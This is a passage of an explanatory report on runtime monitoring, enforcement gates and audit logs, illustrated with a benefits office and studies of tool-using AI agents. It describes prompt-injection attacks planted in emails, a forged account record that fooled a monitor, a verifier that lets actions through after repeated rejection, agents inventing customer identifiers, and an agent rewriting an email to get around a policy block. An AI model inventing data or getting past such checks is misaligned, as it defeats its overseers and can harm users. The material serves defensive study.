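Chance alone can also trigger an alarm based on observed rates. Suppose the software has the same 60% approval rate for both groups. After 20 applicants from each, the observed gap will exceed 5 points about 63% of the time. FairMon can reduce these false alarms by pulling early estimates towards a value that the user chooses in advance.

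If rule C instead limits the long-run gap, the monitor has to estimate it, which is impossible without assumptions. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, prove this with sequences of coin tosses. A coin might land on tails until some unknown toss and on heads ever after, so no finite run of tails reveals the long-run average. Similarly, an approval model could treat both groups equally for 50,000 decisions and then start refusing everyone in one group.

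If each group has a fixed approval rate and the decisions are independent, the monitor can put a 95% confidence interval around the observed gap in approval rates and raise an alarm when the whole interval lies above 5 percentage points. At any single planned check, the interval has a 5% chance of missing the true gap.

But a monitor checks repeatedly, and each check can produce an error. With evenly spaced checks, the chance that at least one interval has missed the true gap is about 14% after five checks and 25% after twenty. An office that acts on the first alarm therefore has a higher than 5% chance of acting on a false one. For a fair coin, *Monitoring of Static Fairness* proves that an ordinary interval is certain to miss the true value at some point if the tosses never end.

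A time-uniform interval has a 5% chance of ever missing the true value, however often the monitor looks. One way to construct it is to divide the 5% among all the looks. The first gets 3.04%, the second 0.76%, the third 0.34%, and look number t gets 5% × 6/(π²t²). These shares add up to 5% even over infinitely many looks. Later looks get tiny shares, so their intervals are wide. A better method, called stitching, divides time into blocks of increasing length and gives each block a share.

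Cano and colleagues give formulas for both kinds of interval. If n is the number of applicants from one group and δ is the allowed chance of error, the margin around that group's approval rate is:

> One planned look: √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)
>
> Every look: √(1.1 × (2 ln(π ln(n)/√6) + ln(2/δ)) / n)

For the gap, the office can allow each group an error of 2.5% and add the two margins:

| Applicants in each group | Margin for one planned look | Margin that holds at every look |
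|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.4 points | 19.6 points |
| 10,000 | 3.0 points | 6.4 points |
| 100,000 | 0.9 points | 2.1 points |

Even the margins for one look are wider than the 4.3 points for 1,000 applicants in the pre-deployment test, because these formulas hold for any approval rate and sample size, while the pre-deployment calculation used a large-sample approximation. If the observed gap stays at 7 points, the monitor needs about 22,000 applicants from each group to establish a breach at one planned look, or about 108,000 if it looks after every decision.

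### How the fairness monitors performed

The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* cover a wider range of systems. The system must be a Markov chain, which means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and never changes. The monitors don't need to be given these probabilities, but they must observe every state, and the system must keep returning to each one.

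The researchers tested these monitors on simulated bank loans and college admissions. On a 2017 laptop, each update took 13 to 54 microseconds on average, depending on how complex the fairness rule was. In the plotted results, which averaged ten simulated runs, the estimates were centred on the true values. The experiments used only the ordinary intervals, so the time-uniform versions have only mathematical support.

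Hidden states make monitoring much harder. In another loan simulation, the monitor observed each applicant's group and the bank's decision but not the credit score. It needed a known upper bound on the mixing time, which is roughly how long the starting state keeps affecting the system, and had to assume that the system had already reached its long-run behavior. The available bound was very cautious, at about 170,000 steps. After 700 million steps, the estimated gap in approval rates was close to its final value, but the confidence interval still covered every possible gap. Narrowing the margin of error to 10 percentage points would have required about a trillion observations, which an office with 200,000 applicants a year would need millions of years to collect.

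A monitor based on a false assumption can also report a wrong result with high confidence. Cano and colleagues describe a system that switches between two coins, one with a 90% chance of heads and the other with 10%. If it rarely switches, a monitor designed for a single coin will report a strong bias, even though heads and tails balance in the long run. For the same reason, a monitor designed for fixed approval rates should restart its count whenever the office retrains its model.

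### Monitoring AI agents

Rules similar to rule A also apply to AI agents. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five rules that each require approval before a risky type of action: deleting something, disabling a protection, paying money, sending information out, or changing a device or its settings. The researchers replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an existing temporal-logic monitor, and through their own scripts, so the study shows which runs a monitor would have flagged, but not how an agent would respond to being stopped.

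The runs came from three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers plant instructions in emails and other text that the agent reads. In STAC, a series of apparently harmless steps ends in a harmful one. R-Judge contains agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The AgentDojo results below are for GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Recorded runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| AgentDojo, successful attacks | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
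| AgentDojo, no attack | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| STAC, attacks | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |
| R-Judge, unsafe | 71 of 301 (23.6%) |
| R-Judge, safe | 44 of 270 (16.3%) |

The rules missed most of the unsafe R-Judge runs because the harm often came from what the agent wrote, such as dangerous advice, rather than from the type of action it took. Across 22 models in AgentDojo, the detection rate ranged from 48% to 92% and the false alarm rate from 17% to 35%.

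The errors arose mainly because the records lacked the events the rules refer to. An AgentDojo user gives one instruction at the start and cannot approve anything later, so a rule against payments without approval flags every payment. In the banking tasks, the five rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks but also 79.2% of ordinary runs. Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple keyword filter would have given the same results. The monitoring software probably did not cause the errors, since on STAC a version of the monitor with a machine-checked proof and a separately developed monitor flagged the same number of runs as MonPoly.

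Approvals are more common in records of agents that talk to their users. In 52.5% of 1,980 runs on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks, the user gave permission before the agent changed anything. τ-bench contains no attacks, so these runs provide no measure of attack detection.

In the banking tasks, a more specific rule worked better. It flagged a payment only if the recipient had not appeared earlier in the account data as a sender or recipient. Compared with flagging every payment that lacked approval, this reduced false alarms from 11 to 6 of the 25 ordinary runs, but detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. In 700 ordinary banking runs by various models, it removed 75 false alarms.

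Translating an agent's actions into events can also introduce errors. The researchers' software recognised approvals by searching the agent's tool names for certain strings of letters. One of these was "ack", for "acknowledge", which also matched tools for the chat service Slack. Correcting this and a similar mistake raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

These monitors read only messages and actions. Others also read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that this reasoning is becoming less dependable as an input.

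### Missing and planted events

If a message about a passed identity check gets lost, the monitor for rule A will raise a false alarm at the next payment. If a message about a withdrawn check gets lost, the monitor can miss a real breach. Messages that arrive in the wrong order can cause both kinds of error.

The monitor can sometimes infer a hidden event from what follows it. The table adapts four abstract examples from Bollig to an office that withdraws identity checks in a system the monitor can't see. The letters and blank entries are assumed to have no other cause.

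| What the monitor sees after a withdrawal | Can it detect the withdrawal? |
|---|---|
| Only events that could have occurred anyway | Never |
| A letter to the applicant two steps later | Yes, after two steps |
| A letter at some point, with no time limit | Yes, but the delay has no upper limit |
| A blank entry in place of the usual event | Immediately |

The office can create something like the blank entry by numbering events across all its systems. If the monitor receives events 811 and 813, it can detect that event 812 is missing, but it can't determine what that event was.

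An attacker can also add false information to the trace. Kekatos and colleagues showed this for their rule about known recipients by inserting a line that looked like an account record and named the attacker. The monitor then accepted the attacker as a known recipient in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. A similar attack on a rule about email recipients succeeded in 99% of flagged runs.

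The researchers then changed the rule to trust a recipient only if the name appeared in the response to a lookup the agent had made. After this change, none of the tested attacks worked, and the monitor flagged as many real attacks and ordinary runs as before. The change would not protect against an attacker who controls the account database or can forge a lookup. Without an attacker, the two versions of the rule gave identical results, so testing on ordinary runs alone would not have revealed the weakness.

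### Delay and false alarms

A monitor can detect an attack too late to stop it. In the AgentDojo recordings, the monitor raised an alarm before the final harmful action in 52.4% of successful attacks, and only at that action in another 17.7%. When the alarm came earlier, the agent typically took one more step before the harmful one. That leaves enough time for software that can refuse the action, but not for a person who reads the alarms the next morning.

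For statistical rules, the delay can last months or years. The time-uniform interval requires 108,000 applicants from each group. If the office has 200,000 applicants a year, half from each group, reaching that number would take about 13 months. Some fairness rules also depend on later outcomes. Baumeister and colleagues monitored COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, by comparing how often it correctly identified reoffenders in different groups. Their rule covers reoffending within two years, so confirming that someone has not reoffended takes two years.

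Even a modest false alarm rate can overwhelm the people who investigate alarms. Kekatos and colleagues consider their five general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking actions. Whether such review is practical depends on how common attacks are. If 100 of every 100,000 runs contained a successful attack, then at the AgentDojo rates the monitor would flag 70 of those attacks and about 29,300 ordinary runs, so about one alarm in 420 would be real.

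Investigating these alarms at five minutes each would take more than 2,400 hours. Staff who have dismissed hundreds of false alarms in a row may also dismiss a real one, a problem known as alarm fatigue. For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the monitor could flag only about 0.07% of ordinary runs.

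## Blocking violations at runtime

A monitor may report an unlawful payment only after the money has been sent, so the office may also want a gate that blocks such payments. Lawyers usually use "enforcement" for what officials do about a breach, such as imposing a fine. In computer science, runtime enforcement means preventing the breach, as Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić (2024) explain in *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification*.

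### What halting a program can enforce

The simplest enforcement mechanism watches a program's steps and halts the program just before a step that would break a rule. Firewalls and many operating-system access controls fit this description. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000), Schneider proved that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties. His argument has three steps:

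1. The mechanism sees only the current run, so it must judge each trace on its own.
2. It cannot see the future. If the trace so far is unacceptable, the mechanism must halt the program even if a later step could put things right, because the program might end before taking that step. No continuation of a rejected trace can therefore count as acceptable.
3. It must reject a forbidden run after finitely many steps, so every forbidden run needs a definite point of breach.

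A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property. Rule A meets them, but Rule B fails the third, and switching the software off would leave pending applications undecided.

Rule D fails the first condition because it compares runs. A mechanism can still enforce a stricter rule that implies Rule D, and Schneider says that mechanisms that claim to stop information leaks do this. For example, the office could block the decision program from ever reading an applicant's ethnicity. This stricter rule is a safety property, but it also blocks harmless uses, such as storing ethnicity for the yearly statistics.

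If rule C must hold at every moment for the decisions made so far, a gate could enforce it by delaying decisions. If the gap were just under 5 points and one more approval in the favoured group would push it above 5, the gate would have to delay that approval until the other group's rate rose. The applicant would then wait because of her group. If the groups are ethnic and "decision" includes the date, enforcing rule C this way breaks rule D.

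The converse of Schneider's theorem is false, because halting a program cannot enforce every safety property. One of his examples is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a breach occurs at a definite moment, but halting the program cannot prevent the breach, since time keeps passing. Halting does work if the limit counts the program's own steps instead of seconds.

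### Actions a mechanism can only observe

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, made this precise by separating actions that a mechanism can block from actions that it can only observe. They compare two rules:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three units of time. The mechanism cannot prevent the failure or change the time, but it can block the next login, so it can enforce the rule.
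- The system must deliver within three units of time after a request. The tick of the clock causes the breach, and the mechanism cannot block that.

Researchers have proved that a halting mechanism can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold. First, every forbidden run must have a finite beginning that ends in a blockable action and has no compliant continuation. Second, a computer must always be able to determine whether a finite trace has a compliant continuation. Third, a run in which nothing has happened yet must comply.

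Rule A meets all of these conditions. The office may be unable to stop the identity service from withdrawing a check, but the breach always occurs with a payment, which the office can block. The 30-day deadline fails the first condition because the breach occurs when day 31 begins.

If a rule is written as a finite state machine, software can determine whether a mechanism can enforce it and, if so, build that mechanism. Pushdown automata add an unlimited stack of memory, so they can express rules such as "after a failure, undo every earlier action in reverse order". Some of these rules are enforceable, but Basin and colleagues proved that no procedure can determine which ones in every case.

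### Suppressing and inserting actions

A mechanism can also change what a program does without halting it, as Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002) described in *More Enforceable Security Policies*. Their edit automaton can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one on its behalf. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended the theory to programs that may run forever.

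Suppose every payment must have an entry in the accounts, which the program writes straight after paying. Between the payment and the entry, the trace breaks the rule, but the next step would repair it. A mechanism that can only halt would have to forbid the payment. An edit automaton can do the following:

1. It suppresses the payment but lets the program continue as if the payment had gone out.
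2. It waits for the program to write the entry.
3. It then releases the payment and the entry together.

If the program crashes before writing the entry, no money leaves. Databases use a similar method for transactions.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce any rule in a class they call renewal properties, provided that doing nothing complies with the rule and a computer can check whether any finite run complies. In a renewal property, an infinite run complies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings comply. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually carry out an audit".

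Rule B is not in the class. An office that decides every application within three weeks complies with rule B, but new applications keep arriving, so there may never be a moment when none is waiting. For the same reason, according to the paper, an edit automaton cannot guarantee that a program eventually releases every resource it opens. An edit automaton could enforce rule B for a single application by keeping it out of the visible trace until the office decides it, but this wouldn't help the applicant get a decision.

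Edit automata also have practical limits. An automaton cannot suppress an email and simulate sending it if the program needs the reply before it can continue. Delaying some actions changes their effect, and inserting an action may require a secret key that the automaton lacks.

Hublet and colleagues therefore label each event by whether the enforcement software can observe it, suppress it or cause it. The software can also act unprompted, for example when a deadline approaches. If it can cause a decision, it can enforce the 30-day rule by deciding every open application at the end of day 30. But an automatic decision could wrongly deny someone money or approve someone who does not qualify.

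A gate can also attach a duty to a permission. In an example from *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), an AI agent may install software only if it accepts a duty to notify the head of information security. The gate allows the installation and returns the duty with the result, but this does not ensure that the agent carries it out. Where the order doesn't matter, it is safer to require the notification first, because "no installation before notification" is a safety property that a gate can enforce. According to the paper, Rego and Cedar, two languages for writing access policies, have no construct for such duties.

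### A gate for rule A

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function that takes a proposed action, its details and the current contents of the database, and returns "allow" or "reject". The gate changes nothing in the database itself. For rule A with the two-year limit, it could work like this whenever the software proposes to pay x:

1. Lock x's identity record so that nobody can change it during the check.
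2. Look for an identity check that x passed within the last two years and that nobody has withdrawn.
3. If there is one, send the payment. Otherwise, refuse it and return the reason.
4. Unlock the record.

Without the lock, a withdrawal could arrive after the gate has looked up the check but before the payment leaves.

This gate would have stopped the breach in the original payment program, which paid people whose checks the office had withdrawn while their payments were in the queue. It would have done so even if the office had not yet found the fault.

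The gate can guarantee that no payment breaks the specification only if every payment passes through it and the software cannot alter the gate or the records it relies on. Schneider warns that a system may have many ways to perform an action, some hidden deep inside it, and a rule about the action covers only those that the engineers have identified. For example, the guarantee fails if a member of staff can log in to the bank directly.

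A gate that relies on records of earlier steps needs those records to be true. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes an online shop's AI agent dealing with a customer who was reluctant to give identifying details. The agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the test environment accepted the lookup and gave the agent access to an account. A gate that checked only whether an identity lookup had succeeded would have allowed whatever the agent did next.

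The gate must also be able to determine from the records whether the rule is met. It can compare a date with a two-year limit, but it cannot apply a standard such as "reasonable steps". Finally, the gate's code must match the specification.

A tool called WhyEnf can automatically check whether many formal rules are enforceable, given a list of events that the software can observe, suppress or cause. People still have to make sure the list is accurate. If payments are listed as events the office can suppress, but the bank has already accepted a batch for the next morning, the tool's answer is unreliable.

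### Four gates for an airline agent

Reddy and colleagues tested gates on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to the customer service benchmark τ-bench. The agent receives written instructions about which bookings it may change, but the airline's tools carry out any correctly formatted request, even a forbidden one. In 78% of the failed runs, the database ended up wrong even though no tool reported an error.

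The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. The researchers ran each task five times with and without four gates, counting a run as successful if it passed the benchmark's check of the final state. The gates raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. In 15 new runs of each task, they raised it from 30.8% to 43.1%.

The second experiment makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it used the same 50 tasks. Nobody has tested these gates on new tasks.

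Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks where a gate refused something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding in all five runs on 26% of tasks, up from 8%.

In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents handled this correctly in all 16 runs with the gates, and in at most one of 16 without them. The gate worked because it checked the booking record rather than what the customer said.

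To measure precision, the researchers counted a refusal as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the refused action.

| Gate | What it refuses | Refusals | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancellations that the airline's rules forbid | 161 | 161 (100%) |
| Read first | Changes to a record the agent has not read | 90 | 70 (78%) |
| Baggage | Forbidden or wrongly priced baggage changes | 42 | 2 (5%) |
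| Passenger count | Any change to the number of passengers | 9 | 9 (100%) |

The cancellation gate accounted for nearly all of the gain. When the researchers removed gates one at a time from a set of these gates plus a fifth candidate, only removing the cancellation gate reduced the success rate. The passenger gate made no errors, but removing it raised success by 4 points. A correct refusal may not help if the agent then fails the task, though differences this small could also be chance.

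The gates also helped a stronger model, GPT-5.2, whose success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. This result comes from a single experiment, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 points.

Gates added little where the tools already enforced the rules. On eight tasks in an online shop whose tools reject forbidden orders, adding gates lowered successes from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the drop came from a bug that made a gate block corrected requests. An office that controls its own payment software can therefore put the check inside the payment function instead of adding a separate gate.

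### The verifier tax

Sah and colleagues got a much less encouraging result when they ran 2,970 episodes of airline and retail tasks on τ-bench with two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In their setup, the same model planned the work, proposed each action and checked it, using different instructions for each role. As the checker, it could send an action back for revision.

For GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of non-compliant proposals. Yet in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. The table compares agents without a verifier to agents whose verifier had the benchmark's policy rules.

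| Model and tasks | Completed: no verifier | Completed: verifier | Completed safely: no verifier | Completed safely: verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Rates of safe completion were low mainly because agents invented data. In 93.7% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail episodes, the agent used identifiers that it had made up or could not trace to the records, as in the John Doe case. The verifier did not cause the low rates, which were between 0% and 2.6% without it.

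The verifier intercepted 94% of violations but missed these, probably because its published instructions required it to approve every tool that searches for data. The rule exists because the agent needs such tools to identify a customer, but the agent also entered its invented names through them. Sah and colleagues propose a gate that rejects any identifier that did not come from an earlier lookup. The gate would also have to accept names and postcodes that the customer had typed.

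The "tax" in the title is the extra computation. Agents with a planner and verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (units of text that a model processes) as agents without them. The planner accounts for some of the extra tokens, so the figures do not show how many come from checking alone.

### Why the two experiments differ

The 42.0% in the airline-gate experiment is the share of tasks that ended with the correct result, while the figure below 5% includes only tasks in which the agent also broke no rule along the way. An agent that guessed a customer's identity and then made the right change could therefore count as a success in the first experiment but not in the second. Overall completion rates on airline tasks are a fairer comparison. The gates raised GPT-4o mini's rate by about 12 points, while the verifier raised the rate of one of the two smaller models by 0.6 points and lowered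 the other's by 3.4 points.

The remaining gap may exist partly because the gates were short programs that read the database, while the verifier was a small language model that judged text. The choice of tasks may also contribute, because many retail tools already reject forbidden actions, and Reddy and colleagues found no benefit from gates in retail either.

The models also differed in how often they recovered from a refusal. On tasks where a gate fired, GPT-5.2 with gates succeeded in 66.7% of runs and GPT-4o mini in 33.1%, though the tasks differed between the two models. After an intervention, GPT-OSS-20B completed about 21% of airline tasks. Sah and colleagues report almost no recovery from safety refusals in retail, but for GPT-OSS-20B they cite only three cases.

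Refusals may not have reduced task completion much. Across all episodes with a verifier, agents completed 18.7% of tasks when they had a refusal but no tool error, compared with 21.3% when they had neither. The small models often failed with or without a refusal. The gates also returned a specific reason for each refusal, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons may account for some of the gain. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

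A system can also guide the agent to a permitted action instead of refusing a forbidden one. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which constrains a model while it writes a tool call so that the call complies with the rules. Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. Like an edit automaton, it replaces the forbidden action, so the agent need not recover from a refusal.

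Dantas and colleagues also graded the evidence for nine main claims about safe agents, using a scale adapted from medicine. Seven received the lowest grade, "very low", which means the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one. The seven include the verifier tax and the claim that runtime enforcement achieves full compliance in closed domains. The team found no independent replication of the verifier tax.

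The grade seems right, but the survey words the claim as "enforcement reduces the rate of safe completion", and in the table above that rate stayed the same or rose slightly in every setting. The survey's systematic search ended in May 2026, before the airline-gate study appeared. That study would probably get a low grade too, since its positive result comes from one research team and one set of 50 tasks.

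### False refusals

Ligatti and colleagues require an enforcement mechanism to be sound, meaning that it lets through only compliant behaviour, and transparent, meaning that it leaves already compliant behaviour essentially unchanged. The baggage gate was far from transparent, because 40 of its 42 refusals blocked a change that the reference solution made.

When violations are rare, most refusals can be wrong, as with a monitor's alarms, but a wrong refusal also harms the applicant. If 10 of the office's 100,000 monthly payments would break rule A and the gate wrongly refuses 0.2% of the others, about 200 people a month do not get money they are entitled to.

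The office can estimate this before the gate starts blocking payments by letting every payment through and recording which ones the gate would have refused. Staff can then examine these records. The gate offers no protection during this trial, so the office may want to keep its old manual checks until the trial ends.

Once the gate is active, the people it wrongly refuses need a quick way to object. If staff can override the gate, the guarantee also depends on their decisions. The office could let only a few officers override it and require a second person to approve each override.

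### Failing open or closed

A gate can crash or lose its connection to the identity records. Payments then go ahead unchecked if the gate fails open, or stop if it fails closed.

The airline gates fail open so that bugs in them don't block legitimate actions. This is reasonable in an experiment, but the guarantee lapses whenever a gate crashes. Someone who learned how to crash the office's gate could get an unlawful payment through.

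The verifier in Sah and colleagues' study also fails open in a sense. If it rejects three proposals in a row, the system carries out the last one anyway. This happened in only 28 episodes, and ending those episodes at that point would have changed the result of just one. In a benefits office, though, a fraudster could get past the verifier just by finding a way to make the agent keep trying after each rejection.

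Failing closed prevents violations of rule A but can harm many more people. Suppose the identity records are unavailable on a day when 10,000 payments are due. At the violation rate in the earlier example, failing open would let through about one unlawful payment, while failing closed would delay 9,999 lawful ones. Failing open would let through many more unlawful payments if an attacker had caused the outage and had hundreds of false claims waiting.

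The office could also copy the identity records each night and use the latest copy during an outage. Most payments could then go ahead, and the gate would miss only withdrawals made since that copy. This would weaken the guarantee slightly, so the specification should state whether it is allowed and for how long.

### Delay

A gate delays every action it checks, including lawful ones. Looking up one identity record usually takes a fraction of a second, which hardly matters for a monthly payment. The delay matters more for a trading firm that must check orders before they reach the market.

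The overhead also depends on how often the gate runs. Schneider points out that checking every machine instruction could add a lot of overhead, while checking each request to open a file adds little because the operating system already handles those requests. For an AI agent, running a few lines of code before each payment takes far less computation than another call to a language model.

There is little published evidence on how much delay enforcement systems add for AI agents. Dantas and colleagues compared six such systems and found that only AgentSpec gave a figure in milliseconds. None of the studies in their review measured how much longer a whole task takes with enforcement.

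### When stopping causes harm

Halting a program prevents its next action, but it can leave something important undone. Schneider's example is a rule that a seller who has taken a customer's payment may do nothing except provide the service. The seller can comply by halting, and the customer loses the money. The stronger rule that the customer must get the service is not a safety property, so halting cannot enforce it.

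The benefits office could cause similar harm when it moves a family from one benefit to another. If the software ends the old benefit and a gate then blocks the first payment of the new one, the family has no income. An edit automaton could delay ending the old benefit until the new payment has passed the gate.

In physical systems, the mechanism must act earlier. Suppose a driverless car must stay at least 20 metres behind the vehicle in front. If the mechanism waits until the gap is 20 metres, braking may come too late, and shutting down the car's software would make things worse. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) therefore describes a mechanism that predicts what the system will do next and can delay or insert actions at any moment.

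For each action that a gate can refuse, engineers need to decide what should happen instead. If an applicant's identity check expired yesterday, the gate must refuse her regular payment under rule A, even if her rent is due tomorrow. But the office's rules also allow an emergency voucher before verification, so the software could issue one with the refusal and book a new identity check.

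## Records and proofs that allow later checking

Suppose that a year after the benefits office paid an applicant, someone complains that it had withdrawn her identity check before paying. An auditor can only test whether the recorded trace follows the specification, because it is too late to watch the run or stop the payment. The auditor's answer therefore depends on what the office recorded at the time.

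### What a record must hold

The log for this applicant has two entries:

> 3 March: identity check passed
>
> 20 March: payment sent

If the software doesn't log withdrawals, the auditor can't settle the complaint. The payment looks lawful, but the log would look the same if an officer had withdrawn the check on 12 March, and the payment would then have broken rule A.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Auditable Agents* (2026). If a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, the verdict is "undecidable", however many other events the system logged. For rule A, this applies only to payments that otherwise look lawful. If the office logs every passed check and the log contains none for this applicant, the payment was unlawful whether or not anyone withdrew anything.

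To recheck a decision, an auditor may need all of the following:

| Item in the record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood at the time | Was the refusal right on the income figure the office had then? |
| Versions of the rule, program and model | Did the office apply the old income limit or the new one? |
| Random choices | Did a lottery select this file for investigation, or did an official? |
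| Time of each event | Was the identity check still valid when the payment left? |
| Outcome and reasons | Does the letter to the applicant match the decision? |
| Refused actions | Did the software keep trying until something got through? |

Refused actions are easy to leave out of a log because they had no effect. Nian and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the email and then gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent worked around the block.

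The auditor also has to know whether an event missing from the log never happened or was never logged. Numbered entries help, as they do for a monitor, but they don't reveal an entry lost from the end of a file. The office can fix this by closing each file with a count of its entries.

### Why a replay can give a different answer

Rule A concerns only the order of events, so the auditor can check it without rerunning any software. To check how the office reached a decision, she may want to replay the decision. *Phase-Conditioned Action Contracts for Auditable Microsurgical Control* (2026) describes an exact replay for a surgical controller, in which the auditor recomputes each command from the recorded observation, the saved model and its settings. She uses the recorded intermediate values only for comparison, because feeding them into the replay could hide an error in an earlier stage.

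Many automated systems can't replay a past decision exactly. If a program takes random numbers from the computer's operating system, each run uses different ones. Kroll and colleagues recommend computing all the random values from one recorded number, called a seed, so that the run can be reproduced. They also point out that some models learn from every decision. Replaying a decision by one of these requires a saved copy of the model as it was just before that decision.

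A language model can give different outputs for the same input, even with a fixed seed. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the output can depend on the order in which the hardware adds numbers, because computers round after each step. In a common number format, for example, (10^16 + 1) − 10^16 gives 0, while (10^16 − 10^16) + 1 gives 1. A server that processes several requests together may add numbers in a different order from one that handles a single request. The resulting difference is usually tiny, but it can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and that word affects all the later ones.

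A different result on replay therefore does not prove tampering. If the auditor reruns the model 100 times and it refuses the applicant in three of those runs, the recorded refusal was unusual but possible. To establish that the model actually produced it, she needs a trustworthy record of the original output.

### Acting first and justifying later

With good records, an office can allow an action first and check it later. Etalle and Winsborough (2007), in *A posteriori compliance control*, proposed this because preventive controls handle unforeseen situations badly and often stop working when data moves to another organisation. In their approach, users get data only if their systems can be audited and they face a penalty for misuse. Software later checks the logs to verify that the users' actions were authorised.

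Cederquist, Corin and colleagues, in *An Audit Logic for Accountability*, had worked out such a mechanism in 2005. One of their examples is a policy that people aged at least 21 may drink alcohol if they pay $10. If Alice drinks a beer, the process is:

1. Nobody stops her. She logs her payment and the drink, together with certified evidence of her age and a reference to the payment.
2. An authority that observed the drink asks her to justify it.
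3. She constructs a formal proof from the policy and her log entries, and a proof checker tests each step.

The policy can require a payment for each drink or only one payment in total. If it requires one for each drink, the same log entry cannot justify two beers. If Alice relied on a permission from Bob, the authority can then ask Bob to prove that he was entitled to give it.

Alice could log nothing, and she would escape punishment unless the authority saw her drink, in which case she would have no proof to offer. Deterrence therefore depends on independent evidence of what people did, and on penalties that outweigh the gain after allowing for the chance of getting caught.

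This approach suits hospitals, where a doctor may urgently need the record of a patient nobody has assigned to her. Dekker's *Flexible Access Control for Dynamic Collaborative Environments* proposes it for health records, with staff providing machine-checkable justifications later. It works less well against an impostor who collects one benefit payment and disappears. The office could use it for officers who issue emergency vouchers, while keeping the gate for regular payments.

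### Committing to a policy in advance

Both approaches assume that the auditor can see the policy. An office may want to keep part of it secret, such as the signs of fraud that trigger an investigation. An applicant could then suspect that officials invented a rule after seeing her name. Kroll and colleagues propose that the office publish a cryptographic commitment to the policy before anyone applies. The commitment keeps the policy secret but prevents the office from later passing off a different policy as the original.

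One way to make a commitment is to use a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can feasibly recover the file from the string or find two files that give the same string.

1. The office chooses a long random number r and computes c = hash(r, policy).
2. It publishes c in a newspaper or official gazette, which fixes the date.
3. Later it gives the policy and r to a court, which recomputes the hash and compares it with c.

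The random number keeps the decision hidden when there are only a few possible decisions. If the office committed to a decision by publishing only hash("approve") or hash("refuse"), anyone could compute both hashes and see which one matched.

An office that makes a cryptographic commitment to a policy can still commit to gibberish or later refuse to reveal what it committed to. A court can penalise the refusal, but it still won't know what the policy was. Kroll and colleagues therefore add zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data.

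### How a zero-knowledge proof works

Suppose the office wants to prove that it added up two payslips correctly, without revealing the amounts a and b or the total t. It can use a different kind of commitment:

> com(m, r) = g^m × h^r

Here m is the hidden amount and r is a random number. The public numbers g and h belong to a system of arithmetic with remainders in which nobody can feasibly find a power of h that equals g. The office publishes com(a, r₁), com(b, r₂) and com(t, r₃). Anyone can multiply the first two and divide by the third:

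> D = g^(a + b − t) × h^(r₁ + r₂ − r₃)

If the total is right, g drops out and D = h^x, where x = r₁ + r₂ − r₃. If it is wrong, the office can't find any x for which D = h^x. So it only has to prove that it knows x:

1. The office picks a new random number k and sends the auditor K = h^k.
2. The auditor tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the office reveals k, and the auditor checks that h^k = K. On tails, it reveals k + x, and she checks that h^(k + x) = K × D.

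An office that could give both k and k + x could subtract one from the other to get x, so it must know x. An office that doesn't know x can prepare only one of the two answers, so it has a 50% chance of getting caught in each round. After 20 rounds with a new k each time, its chance of escaping is about one in a million. The auditor learns nothing about the payslips, because k and k + x each look like a random number on their own.

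The office can replace the coin tosses with digits from a hash of the messages, which produces a file that anyone can check later. Similar methods handle multiplication and comparison, so they can cover a whole program. The proof must also show that each number is within a set limit, because a sum that exceeds the range of the arithmetic would wrap around to a small number.

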